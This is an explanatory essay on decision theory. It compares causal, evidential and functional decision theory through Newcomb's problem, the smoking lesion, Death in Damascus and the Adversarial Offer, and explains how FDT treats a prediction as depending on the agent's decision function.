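# Functional decision theory and extended causal decision theory: can they be reconciled on acausal influence?

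## What do causal and functional decision theory disagree about?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its options will lead to. The main theories all weigh an option's possible outcomes by their probabilities, but differ in which probabilities they use. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks options by what they would cause, and holds fixed whatever they do not cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks options by how good an outcome the agent should expect on learning that it had taken them. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a replacement for both. FDT ranks options by what would follow if they were the output of the agent's decision function, the rule that turns its beliefs and goals into an act.

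As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the three theories give the same advice whenever the agent's act correlates only with things it causes, which is the case for most decisions in life. The theories disagree when the act correlates with something it doesn't cause, for instance because somebody has predicted the act or because a copy of the agent faces the same choice.

### Expected utility, conditioning and intervention

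The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, and concludes that she should not study. This is an argument from dominance. One option dominates another if it turns out better whatever the state of the world. The argument fails here because studying makes passing more likely.

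Calculating expected utility avoids the mistake. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that option. Suppose passing gives the student a utility of 100, studying lowers her utility by 20, and her chance of passing is 80% if she studies and 40% if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 100 = 40.

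She might get those percentages from a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values of several variables. Suppose that out of every 100 students on her course, 40 study and pass, 10 study and fail, 20 pass without studying and 30 fail without studying. Conditioning on a variable having a certain value means removing the cases where it has a different value and rescaling the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. Of the 50 who study, 40 pass, so P(pass | study) = 40/50 = 0.8. In general, P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), which is defined only when P(A) is above zero.

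But the students who study may differ from those who don't. Suppose half the students are conscientious. Conscientious students study 80% of the time, and they pass 90% of the time with study and 80% without it. The others study 20% of the time, and they pass 40% of the time with study and 30% without it. These figures reproduce the joint distribution exactly, yet studying now adds only ten percentage points to anyone's chance of passing. We can show the difference with a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Here the arrows run from conscientiousness to studying, from conscientiousness to passing, and from studying to passing.

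An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value and cuts its dependence on its own causes. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026), each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes, and an intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant. The variable's causes stay as they were, so under do(study) half the students are still conscientious, and the chance of a pass is the average of 90% and 40%, which is 65%. Under do(not study) it is the average of 80% and 30%, or 55%. Intervening therefore compares a course on which everybody studies with one on which nobody does, whereas conditioning compares the people who study with the people who don't.

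With A for the act, U for utility and E for expected value, the two older theories are then:

EDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | A = a]

CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(A = a)]

If the agent has observed something relevant, both formulas also condition on that observation. For a student who cannot tell which sort she is, the EDT formula gives 60 for studying and 40 for not studying, so she should study. The CDT formula gives 65 − 20 = 45 for studying and 55 for not studying, so she should not study. Philosophers developed CDT without these graphs, for example by using the probabilities of conditionals such as "if she were to study, she would pass". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the various versions of CDT make equivalent recommendations in cases that meet their background assumptions.

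### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that split the field. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) first published it, asking readers to imagine a being whose power to predict their choices they trusted almost completely. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. She has already made her prediction and left.

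| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Retellings of Newcomb's problem often leave its conditions vague, but *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) sets them out in detail. The predictor is part of the physical world and does not see the future. The agent has ample time to think after the boxes are filled, and nothing she thinks then can affect their contents. The predictor is equally reliable about people who take one box and people who take two. Nothing the agent knows about herself, such as an initial leaning towards one box, should change how likely she thinks the prediction is to match her choice, whichever she makes.

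Take utility to be proportional to money. For EDT the agent conditions on each act:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one box, by a wide margin. For CDT the agent intervenes on the act. The graph has no arrow from the act to the prediction. What links them is a common cause, the agent's predisposition, and the intervention cuts the arrow from predisposition to act. The probability that the opaque box is full is therefore the same under do(one box) as under do(both boxes). Call that credence q:

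- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever q is, and CDT recommends both boxes.

The EDT and CDT agents both accept that dominance reasoning fails in the exam case if passing depends on studying. Newcomb's problem is similar, except that the choice is strong evidence about the contents of the box but does not cause them. The EDT agent thinks this evidential dependence is enough to rule out the dominance argument, and the CDT agent does not.

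The two theories can disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Lewis (1979) calculated in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that they disagree when the predictor's reliability, averaged over the two choices, exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With prizes of a thousand and a million, this threshold is 0.5005. Neal uses the low threshold to argue that Newcomb problems could actually happen, with a predictor who merely exploits statistical patterns in people. He thinks taking both boxes is clearly right in such cases. He also notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

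### The twin and the lesion

Two further cases have the same payoffs. In the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and must each cooperate or defect. Each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

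Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is Newcomb's problem with different details. Each prisoner can take a sure thousand and may also receive a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she gets the million. She gets it if her partner leaves his thousand, whereas in Newcomb's problem she gets it if a predictor expects her to leave hers. One good way to predict somebody is to put a replica of them in the same situation and watch what it does, and a like-minded partner can serve as that replica. The computation is therefore the same, except that q is now the credence that the twin cooperates. EDT recommends cooperating, because cooperation is evidence that the twin cooperates too, and CDT recommends defecting. Lewis defended defecting and two-boxing, however alike the partners and however reliable the predictor. To people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too outlandish to matter,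 he replied that prisoners' dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

The smoking lesion problem prompts the opposite intuition. It is set in a world where smoking does not cause lung cancer. The two are correlated only because an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000, and she cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Sjölander notes that to statisticians this is ordinary confounding, because the lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer.

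Suppose for simplicity that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Conditioning then gives $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, so EDT recommends refraining. Intervening on the choice doesn't change the chance of cancer, so CDT recommends smoking for the extra $1,000. In this case it is EDT that looks foolish to most people, because the agent gives up a pleasure to avoid bad news without improving her health.

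| | What settles the million | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | an earlier prediction | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | the twin's choice | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | cancer, which the lesion makes likely | refrain | smoke | smoke |

### Why want a theory that one-boxes and smokes?

The simplest reason to favor functional decision theory is the payoff. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what sort of agent would do best on average when facing Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion. Their answer is an agent that takes one box and smokes. They report that Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that nobody could consistently be that sort of agent. Gibbard and Harper's reasoning is that in both problems, a process that the physical act does not affect determines whether the agent gets the million, and the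 agent then either takes or leaves a sure thousand, so if leaving the thousand is silly in one problem, it ought to be silly in the other.

Against this, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat an argument that Yudkowsky first gave in 2010. In it, a CDT agent is offered a binding commitment to take only one box, which takes effect before the predictor makes a prediction, and another not to smoke, which takes effect before any cancer spreads. She would gladly accept the first, because binding herself causes the predictor to expect one box, but she would turn down the second, because it does nothing for her health. So the two problems differ in a way that matters by CDT's own standard.

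Causal decision theorists can accept all of that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually hold that cultivating a disposition to one-box may well be rational, but that one-boxing itself is still irrational and Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays people for what they will do, however they reach that choice, and that an agent only needs to be predictably a one-boxer to collect. The commitment argument does show that a prediction differs from a lesion while there is still time to influence the prediction, but the two sides disagree about whether that difference should still count once the prediction has been made.

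The smoking half of the combination rests on a weaker example, the smoking lesion problem. The lesion affects the agent's choice by making her like smoking. Once she notices that she likes it, she already has evidence of the lesion, and choosing to smoke adds none. This "tickle defence" lets EDT recommend smoking. But if the agent in Newcomb's problem can detect her own predisposition, the same defence makes EDT recommend taking both boxes, so it doesn't produce the combination of smoking and one-boxing. Neal's condition on self-knowledge rules out the assumption that she can detect it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that EDT has this defence, call the lesion problem "badly confused", and keep it mainly for its history.

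Their cleaner objection to EDT is what they call the cosmic ray problem. An agent may take $1 or $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Then, conditional on her taking the $100, a ray has very probably struck her and she is $900 down. EDT therefore recommends the $1, which makes her belief about herself come true. If she instead treats her act as an intervention, the correlation between the $100 and the ray disappears, and she takes the $100. Someone who wants to one-box therefore has reason not to justify it by conditioning on the act.

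There are two ways to build a decision theory that recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. One is FDT, on which the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision function, but the lesion does not. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of dependence subjunctive dependence. The other is an extended causal decision theory, meaning any variant of CDT on which a choice can make a difference to predictions or copies of the agent that the physical act does not cause. Both allow for acausal influence, where some fact depends on the agent's choice but not through the physical effects of the act. The question is whether they are one theory or two.

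In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) make a respectable case for treating FDT as "a version of CDT with two key differences": the agent chooses a decision rule rather than an act, as in CDT, and the arrows in its graph represent logical consequences as well as physical ones. They also concede that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would find out where the logical arrows go.

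## Does ordinary causal decision theory ignore correlations the agent believes in?

One complaint against causal decision theory is that an agent who takes both boxes must have forgotten how good the predictor is. Writing out her beliefs shows that she hasn't. Suppose that before she deliberates, she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever she takes. Her joint distribution over act and prediction is then:

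| | Predictor expected one box (opaque box full) | Predictor expected two boxes (opaque box empty) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Takes both boxes | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If she learns that she has taken both boxes, she should think the opaque box is full with probability 0.005/0.5 = 0.01. If she learns that she has taken one, the probability should be 0.99. EDT uses these two probabilities. CDT does not, because her act does not cause the prediction. Under do(both boxes), the prediction keeps its probability from the bottom row, so the box is full with probability 0.5, which is the value of q, the CDT agent's credence that the box is full. Under either intervention, the prediction is correct with probability 0.5. CDT therefore values two-boxing at 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000, although the agent would expect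 only $11,000 if she learned that she had two-boxed.

The CDT agent still believes everything in the table. Huttegger (2023) writes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that CDT "does not deny the evidential link between acts and states". She would give odds of 99 to 1 on a side bet that the prediction will match her act. The 0.5 is not her forecast of what she will find in the box after taking both. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject CDT, grant this. They call the scenarios an agent constructs to compare her options "hypotheticals", and liken them to notes on scratch paper, which she makes from her beliefs but does not believe.

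So the causal theorist can answer that intervening differs from forecasting. A falling barometer is good evidence of rain, but someone deciding whether to push the needle down with a finger should set that correlation aside, because pushing the needle does not affect the weather. The two sides disagree about whether the act is related to the prediction in the same way that pushing the needle is related to the weather.

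### Three graphs for one story

Whether the correlation persists under an intervention depends on the causal graph, which the joint distribution alone does not determine. Contributors to online discussions of Newcomb's problem have disagreed about which of three graphs the story justifies.

| Graph | Does it fit the joint distribution? | Chance of a full box under do(both boxes) | CDT recommends |
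|---|---|---|---|
| Act and prediction are separate causes of the payoff | No | 0.5 | both boxes |
| A predisposition causes both act and prediction, which cause the payoff | Yes | 0.5 | both boxes |
| The act causes the prediction, and both cause the payoff | Yes | 0.01 | one box |

If the act and the prediction are separate causes with nothing connecting them, they are independent. Every cell of the joint distribution would then be 0.25, and the predictor would be guessing. An agent who started from this graph would be ignoring a correlation given in the story, and some critics think two-boxers do this.

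But the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw for a CDT agent, with her predisposition as a common cause, can reproduce the joint distribution exactly. It does so if half of all agents are predisposed to one-box, everyone acts on her predisposition, and the predictor reads it correctly 99% of the time. The two-boxer's model therefore includes the correlation between act and prediction, and the two become independent only when she intervenes on her act.

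CDT's own formula recommends taking one box if the causal graph has an arrow from the act to the prediction. The argument for drawing that arrow starts with a perfect predictor, whose prediction is guaranteed to match the act. If the prediction were upstream of the act, intervening on the act would leave the prediction unchanged, and the two could differ. The prediction must therefore be downstream. Opponents reply that arrows in a causal graph have to follow physical causation, and the prediction was made before the act.

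The mathematics allows an arrow that points backwards in time, but an arrow also implies what would happen if something other than the agent's usual motives settled her act. Suppose that after the predictor has filled the boxes, a random device that nobody foresaw takes over the agent's hand. The predictor will be right half the time if a predisposition explains the correlation, but still 99% of the time if the act causes the prediction. Neal's predictor cannot see the future, so she would be right half the time. The graph with the predisposition is therefore correct when read as an ordinary causal graph.

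An agent might never learn from her own experience that her choice doesn't cause the prediction. Suppose several copies of a learning program each steer one robot arm, and all the arms move in unison. Each copy's data fit the hypothesis that it controls every arm, and it would need other data to learn that it controls only one. Likewise, an agent with a long record of Newcomb problems would find that the box is full when she one-boxes as reliably as if she had filled it herself. Someone who wants to use that regularity in choosing has three options. They can justify an arrow from act to prediction in the causal graph on other grounds, as the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn tries to do. They can give the arrows a meaning that is not purely causal, or they can drop the graph and give the agent a separate distribution for each policy she might follow.

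### Impossible interventions

With a 99% accurate predictor, an intervention moves probability onto combinations of act and prediction that the agent thinks are rare, and with a perfect predictor, onto combinations she thinks never occur. Yudkowsky and Soares base their main charge against CDT on this. They imagine a CDT agent walking away from a perfect predictor with $1,000. Asked what would have happened if she had taken one box, she holds the empty box fixed and answers that she would have left with nothing. In that scenario, a predictor she believes to be infallible has made a mistake. They argue that both EDT and CDT agents mishandle the correlations between their acts and their surroundings, since EDT agents cannot imagine breaking them and CDT agents imagine breaking too many.

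Considering an impossible combination is not by itself a mistake. A perfect barometer never points to "storm" on a fine day, yet it makes sense to say what would happen if someone moved its needle there. To support the charge, a critic needs a case in which breaking the correlation leads the agent to do something foolish by her own standards.

Newcomb's problem is a poor candidate, because the causal theorist can also reply that the agent may revise q as she deliberates. Noticing that she is leaning towards two boxes gives her evidence about the prediction. The standard rule for such updates, Jeffrey conditionalization, multiplies her new credence in each act by the old probability of a full box given that act, and adds the results. At 90% confidence that she will take both boxes, q falls to 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108, and at certainty it falls to 0.01. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of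 a Causal Decision Theorist*, points out that the agent grows steadily more pessimistic about the million, but two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead throughout. Once she is certain, CDT values two-boxing at $11,000, which is what she expects to get. But it values one-boxing at $10,000, even though she believes that people who one-box average $990,000. Revising q therefore corrects the figure only for the act she chooses.

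The philosopher Ellery Eells hoped to show, with a general version of the tickle defence, that deliberation removes the correlation altogether. As Huttegger explains, Eells assumed that whatever makes a rational agent predictable has to work through her beliefs and desires, which she can come to know. Huttegger finds that evidential and causal decision theory agree more widely than earlier writers thought, but can still conflict when the agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent. In Neal's version of Newcomb's problem, self-knowledge does not remove the correlation, which lasts until she chooses, and CDT sets it aside throughout.

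A better case for the charge is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper made famous. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death follows an appointment book based on perfect predictions, and an agent in Damascus learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, but Death will be wherever she goes, so she does better to stay and save the $1,000. A CDT agent who expects to stay infers that Death will be in Damascus, treats his location as fixed, and prefers Aleppo. Once she expects to flee, she prefers Damascus for the same reason.

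James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, proposes that she adjust her credences until both options look equally good. If p is her credence that she will stay, and therefore that Death will be in Damascus, staying looks worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 and fleeing looks worth p × $1,000,000 − $1,000. These are equal when p = 0.5005. She then ranks her options as though each gave her about an even chance of survival, even though she is certain that she will die.

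Yudkowsky and Soares offer her, for $1, a random coin that even Death cannot predict. Using it would give her a real 50% chance of living. She turns it down because, according to her hypotheticals, she already has that chance. To save a dollar, she gives up an even chance of something she values at a million. She refuses the coin because she ranks her options by something other than her forecast, so replying that an intervention is not a forecast does not answer the objection.

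### Bets on deterministic laws

Deterministic laws of nature would constrain an agent as tightly as a perfect predictor would, because the distant past and the laws together settle what she will do. Under CDT, she must hold fixed whatever she does not cause, including the past and the laws. Schwarz (2014) observes in *Decision-making under determinism* that she cannot hold both fixed and still suppose that she does anything other than what she will do. Determinism would therefore raise a problem for CDT without perfect predictors, which may seem too artificial to count against a theory.

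In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed turns this into a choice between two bets. Bet 1 wins $10 if a proposition P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 has the better payoff whether or not P is true. P is the proposition that the past determines that the agent will take Bet 2. CDT recommends Bet 1, even though she is certain to lose $1 if she takes it and certain to win $1 if she takes Bet 2. Schwarz does not share Ahmed's verdict. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, he doubts that such a proposition is outside the agent's control, since it implies something about what she is about to do.

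Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, uses a proposition strictly about the past. Let D be a set of deterministic laws that the agent thinks more likely than not to be true. In the first bet, she affirms D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down, and she cares only about being right. She should obviously raise her hand. For the second bet, let H be the proposition that the world at the first moment of 1900 was in a state from which D entails that she raises her hand now. She receives a million if H is true, and a further thousand if she keeps her hand down, which are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. She cannot affect the year 1900, so the reasoning that favors taking both boxes also favors keeping her hand down.

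Elga proves that no theory can give both verdicts if it ranks options by their expected value on the supposition that the agent takes them. EDT and the usual forms of CDT both rank options this way. The letters below stand for the probabilities the agent uses when she supposes each act. Two cells are zero because, if D is true, she raises her hand exactly when H is true.

| Supposed act | H and D | H without D | D without H | Neither |
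|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Keep hand down | 0 | d | e | f |

- In the first bet, raising the hand wins with probability a and keeping it down wins with probability d + f. The obvious verdict requires d + f < a.
- In the second bet, raising the hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. If keeping it down is to win however small T is beside M, then a + b ≤ d.
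- Together these give d + f < a ≤ d − b, so b + f < 0. Probabilities cannot be negative, so no such numbers exist.

The EDT agent raises her hand in the second bet. The causal theorist has to give something up, and Elga, himself a causal theorist, admits he wishes he didn't have to choose. One response he describes keeps the laws fixed and lets the past depend counterfactually on the act, but this means rejecting the two-boxing verdict in the second bet. Another, due to Boris Kment, calculates an option's value after conditioning on the option's being compatible with every truth beyond the agent's causal influence. Williamson and Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, suggest adding impossible worlds to the standard account of counterfactuals. A causal theorist could then accept that her interventions are impossible and deny that this is a defect.

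Fusco defends CDT by appealing to how an agent revises her credences. Elga's proof applies one probability function to both bets, but the prizes affect what an agent expects to do. So an agent who comes to each bet with the same beliefs may have different beliefs in the two cases by the time she acts.

Fusco illustrates this with an agent in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that the agent would go. An agent who is 75% confident of staying values staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75. In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, the agent gradually shifts her credence towards whichever option currently looks better, and ends up sure that she will stay. In a second case, a predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if she predicted that the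 agent would stay, and a transparent box in Secaucus holds $5. This is a Newcomb problem, so from the same starting point the agent ends up sure that she will go. Fusco concludes that Elga has shown only that nobody can make both choices with the same final credences. If the agent faces both of Elga's bets at once, with one hand to raise or keep down, the prizes add together and she weighs the reward for being right about D against T.

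This works for the New Jersey cases, but the bets on laws are harder. If the agent holds the past fixed, H is equally likely whichever act she supposes, so d = a + b and raising her hand cannot be the better option in the first bet. If she instead holds the laws fixed, D is equally likely whichever act she supposes. Then a and e both equal her credence in D, which is over one half, so d is under one half. Raising her hand is then the better option in the second bet whenever M is large enough compared with T.

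Both results hold for any credences on which D is more likely than not, so letting the credences change does not help. To get both verdicts, the agent must let the past vary with her act in the first bet and the laws vary with it in the second. Fusco denies that her approach must specify whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise. The inequalities suggest that it must, and that the answer must differ between the two bets.

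### The Adversarial Offer

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a case in which the agent can walk away unharmed, unlike in the cases involving Death and determinism. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe that her prediction is accurate with probability 0.75, and the buyer cannot randomize in a way that the seller is unable to predict.

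Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money with probability 0.25. On average he gets back 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar and loses $0.25, so an EDT agent buys nothing. For the CDT calculation, let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted he would take the first box and the second box, and p₀ his credence that she predicted he would take neither. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. CDT therefore values at least one box at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, so a buyer who follows CDT pays.

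Revising his credences during deliberation does not help the buyer, because the argument holds for all values of p₀, p₁ and p₂. Saying that the $0.50 is not a forecast does not help either. The buyer agrees that it isn't, and once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. The causal theorist also can't say that the buyer, like the two-boxer, is making the best of a bad situation, because the buyer can decline at no cost.

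Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she proposes to cancel the offer for $0.20. A CDT buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he can, and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept his money by refusing on both days. On Monday he takes into account the correlation between his Tuesday choice and the prediction, because that choice is then just another fact for him to predict. So CDT makes him ignore the correlation only for the act he is choosing now.

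Causal theorists already accept that their advice can change over time, since CDT favors committing to one-boxing only before the prediction. They explain the change by saying that the agent has since lost causal control over the contents of the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that no such loss occurs between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller had already made her prediction on Sunday.

To avoid losing money to the seller, a CDT agent would have to be completely unpredictable, as some defenders might say a proper one would be. A seller who is right only 55% of the time about which box he takes can still profit by putting any amount between $2 and about $2.22 in the box that she expects him to leave. Tossing a coin would not help him, because the seller can arrange to empty both boxes if she sees him randomize. Other defenders require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still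 looks best to the agent once he knows he will make it. None of his three options meets this requirement, because if he expects to take one box, the other looks better, and if he expects to take neither, both look full.

The most promising repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss gives the buyer several probability distributions instead of one, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. He judges each option by the distribution on which it does worst. Buying either box then looks bad, so he declines. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is $1,000 better on every distribution. This would save the dominance argument for two-boxing, but the agent would have to give up the single joint distribution that CDT used to get its value for q.

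## How does functional decision theory let a choice change a prediction already made?

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer loses money because he values each box as though his choice were unrelated to where the seller put the cash. An FDT agent also compares her options by intervening on a graph, but she intervenes on the output of the function that produces her act, not on the act itself. The prediction also depends on that output, so it differs between the scenarios she compares. Her choice doesn't change what is already in the boxes. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain, she knows that no signal travels from her act to the past, but she thinks it foolish to imagine a different act alongside the same prediction.

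### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, although neither affects the other. The inference is not certain because either calculator could be faulty. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behavior of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. In Newcomb's problem, the agent corresponds to one calculator and the predictor's model of her to the other. The model may be a computer simulation or notes on paper, and its errors explain why the predictor is right only 99% of the time.

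Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator displays. What she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if it had displayed something else. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. Suppose the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. Their colors match, but a different color in Paris would have made no difference to the color in Tokyo.

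These examples stop short of a definition. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis, offers one on their behalf. Proposition B subjunctively depends on proposition A if any of these holds:

- A and B describe physical events, and B causally depends on A.
- A states what an agent's decision function outputs for some input, and B is a logical consequence of A.
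- A states what an agent's decision function outputs for some input, and B describes the agent's act.

### The formula

Let F be the variable for what the agent's decision function outputs, given her beliefs, her graph and what she has observed. In the notation used above for the two older theories:

FDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(F = a)]

This is the CDT formula with F in place of the physical act A. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) summarize it as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." The theories also treat observations differently. A CDT agent conditions on what she sees, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on the output her function gives for that observation. This difference matters when, for example, both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent.

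The formula needs a causal graph with variables for mathematical facts, such as the value of 6288 + 1048, as well as the physical facts in an ordinary causal graph. One of the mathematical variables stands for the output of the procedure that is using the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this circularity is harmless, since the agent can refer to an output without knowing what it is, and a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

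Yudkowsky and Soares first considered a more ambitious operator, which would update an agent's beliefs as if any chosen mathematical sentence were true. The agent could use it to ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They could not see how to define this operator, so they instead assume that the agent already has a graph of logical and causal dependencies, and they apply the ordinary do operator to that graph.

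### Why the prediction changes

In Newcomb's problem the FDT agent's graph has arrows from F to her act and from F to the prediction. The prediction has an arrow to the contents of the opaque box, and the act and the contents together determine the payoff. She evaluates one-boxing as follows:

1. She sets F to "one box".
2. Her act follows with certainty, and the prediction matches it with probability 0.99.
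3. The opaque box is therefore full with probability 0.99, and one-boxing is worth $990,000.

She then sets F to "both boxes". The opaque box is now full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing has an expected value of $11,000. This is less than the expected value of one-boxing, so she takes one box.

EDT gives the same two figures, but she reached them without conditioning on her act. The difference matters once she has worked out what FDT recommends. She is then almost certain that she will take one box, and 99% sure that the opaque box is full, but she should still not switch to taking both boxes for the extra thousand. To evaluate that option, she has to suppose that F is "both boxes", and on that supposition the opaque box is probably empty, however sure she is that it is actually full.

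She rejects the dominance argument for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares compare varying the act while holding the prediction fixed to imagining a calculator that works perfectly yet displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048. They add that each way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance. Under theirs, the agent holds fixed the match between prediction and act, so switching to two boxes makes her poorer. Neither side can then cite dominance as independent support, because each relies on its own account of "what would happen if" to compare the acts.

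### Why the lesion does not

The smoking lesion works by changing what the agent wants. Her decision function depends on her goals, so Yudkowsky and Soares put two outputs into her graph, F₁ for an agent who likes smoking and F₂ for one who mildly dislikes it. The lesion determines which output controls her act, and she cannot tell which one does.

Take an agent who does in fact like smoking, and who therefore intervenes on F₁. Let p be her credence that she has the lesion, and q her credence that F₂ is "smoke". Her expected utilities are:

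| | Lesion (probability p) | No lesion (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| F₁ = smoke | $11,000 | $990,000 + q × $1,000 |
| F₁ = refrain | $10,000 | $990,000 + q × $1,000 |

Unlike the prediction, the cancer does not depend on a computation of what she will decide, so no arrow runs from F₁ to the lesion, and p is the same in both rows. Smoking is better by p × $1,000, so she smokes.

An arrow can't run from the lesion to F₁ either. Soares and Levinstein point out that a function's output for a given input is fixed, so nothing in the agent's body can alter it. A lesion can only affect whether that output controls what the agent does. They apply this to Joyce's Murder Lesion, in which an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a lesion that makes them bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and all those who shoot miss. Of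 people without it, 10% shoot, and all those who shoot hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and not shooting 0.

Two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so conditioning on the act gives shooting a value of about −16.7. Soares and Levinstein suppose that some people act on a hard-wired impulse whatever FDT recommends, while the rest follow FDT. If the lesion is as common among FDT followers as in the whole population, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 to them, and FDT recommends it. Other assumptions would give other answers. Soares and Levinstein also concede that people who shoot may end up worse off on average than people who don't, and attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Two-boxers explain the missing million in Newcomb's problem in much the same way, but the two sides disagree about which correlations can be excused like this.

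XOR Blackmail combines a prediction with a mere correlation. An agent hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An infallible and honest predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either the house has no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house has no termites, so an EDT agent pays. An FDT agent reasons that her function's output affects whether the letter arrives, but not whether the house has termites. With a policy of paying, she would get the letter whenever the house had no termites and lose $1,000 each time, so she refuses.

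Predictors are harder to classify than termites. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Barnett quotes, the predictor may rely on the agent's genes, her childhood or her responses to inkblots. Predicting from a gene is close to testing for a lesion. Whether FDT recommends one-boxing in that case depends on when two systems count as running the same algorithm.

### Supposing the impossible

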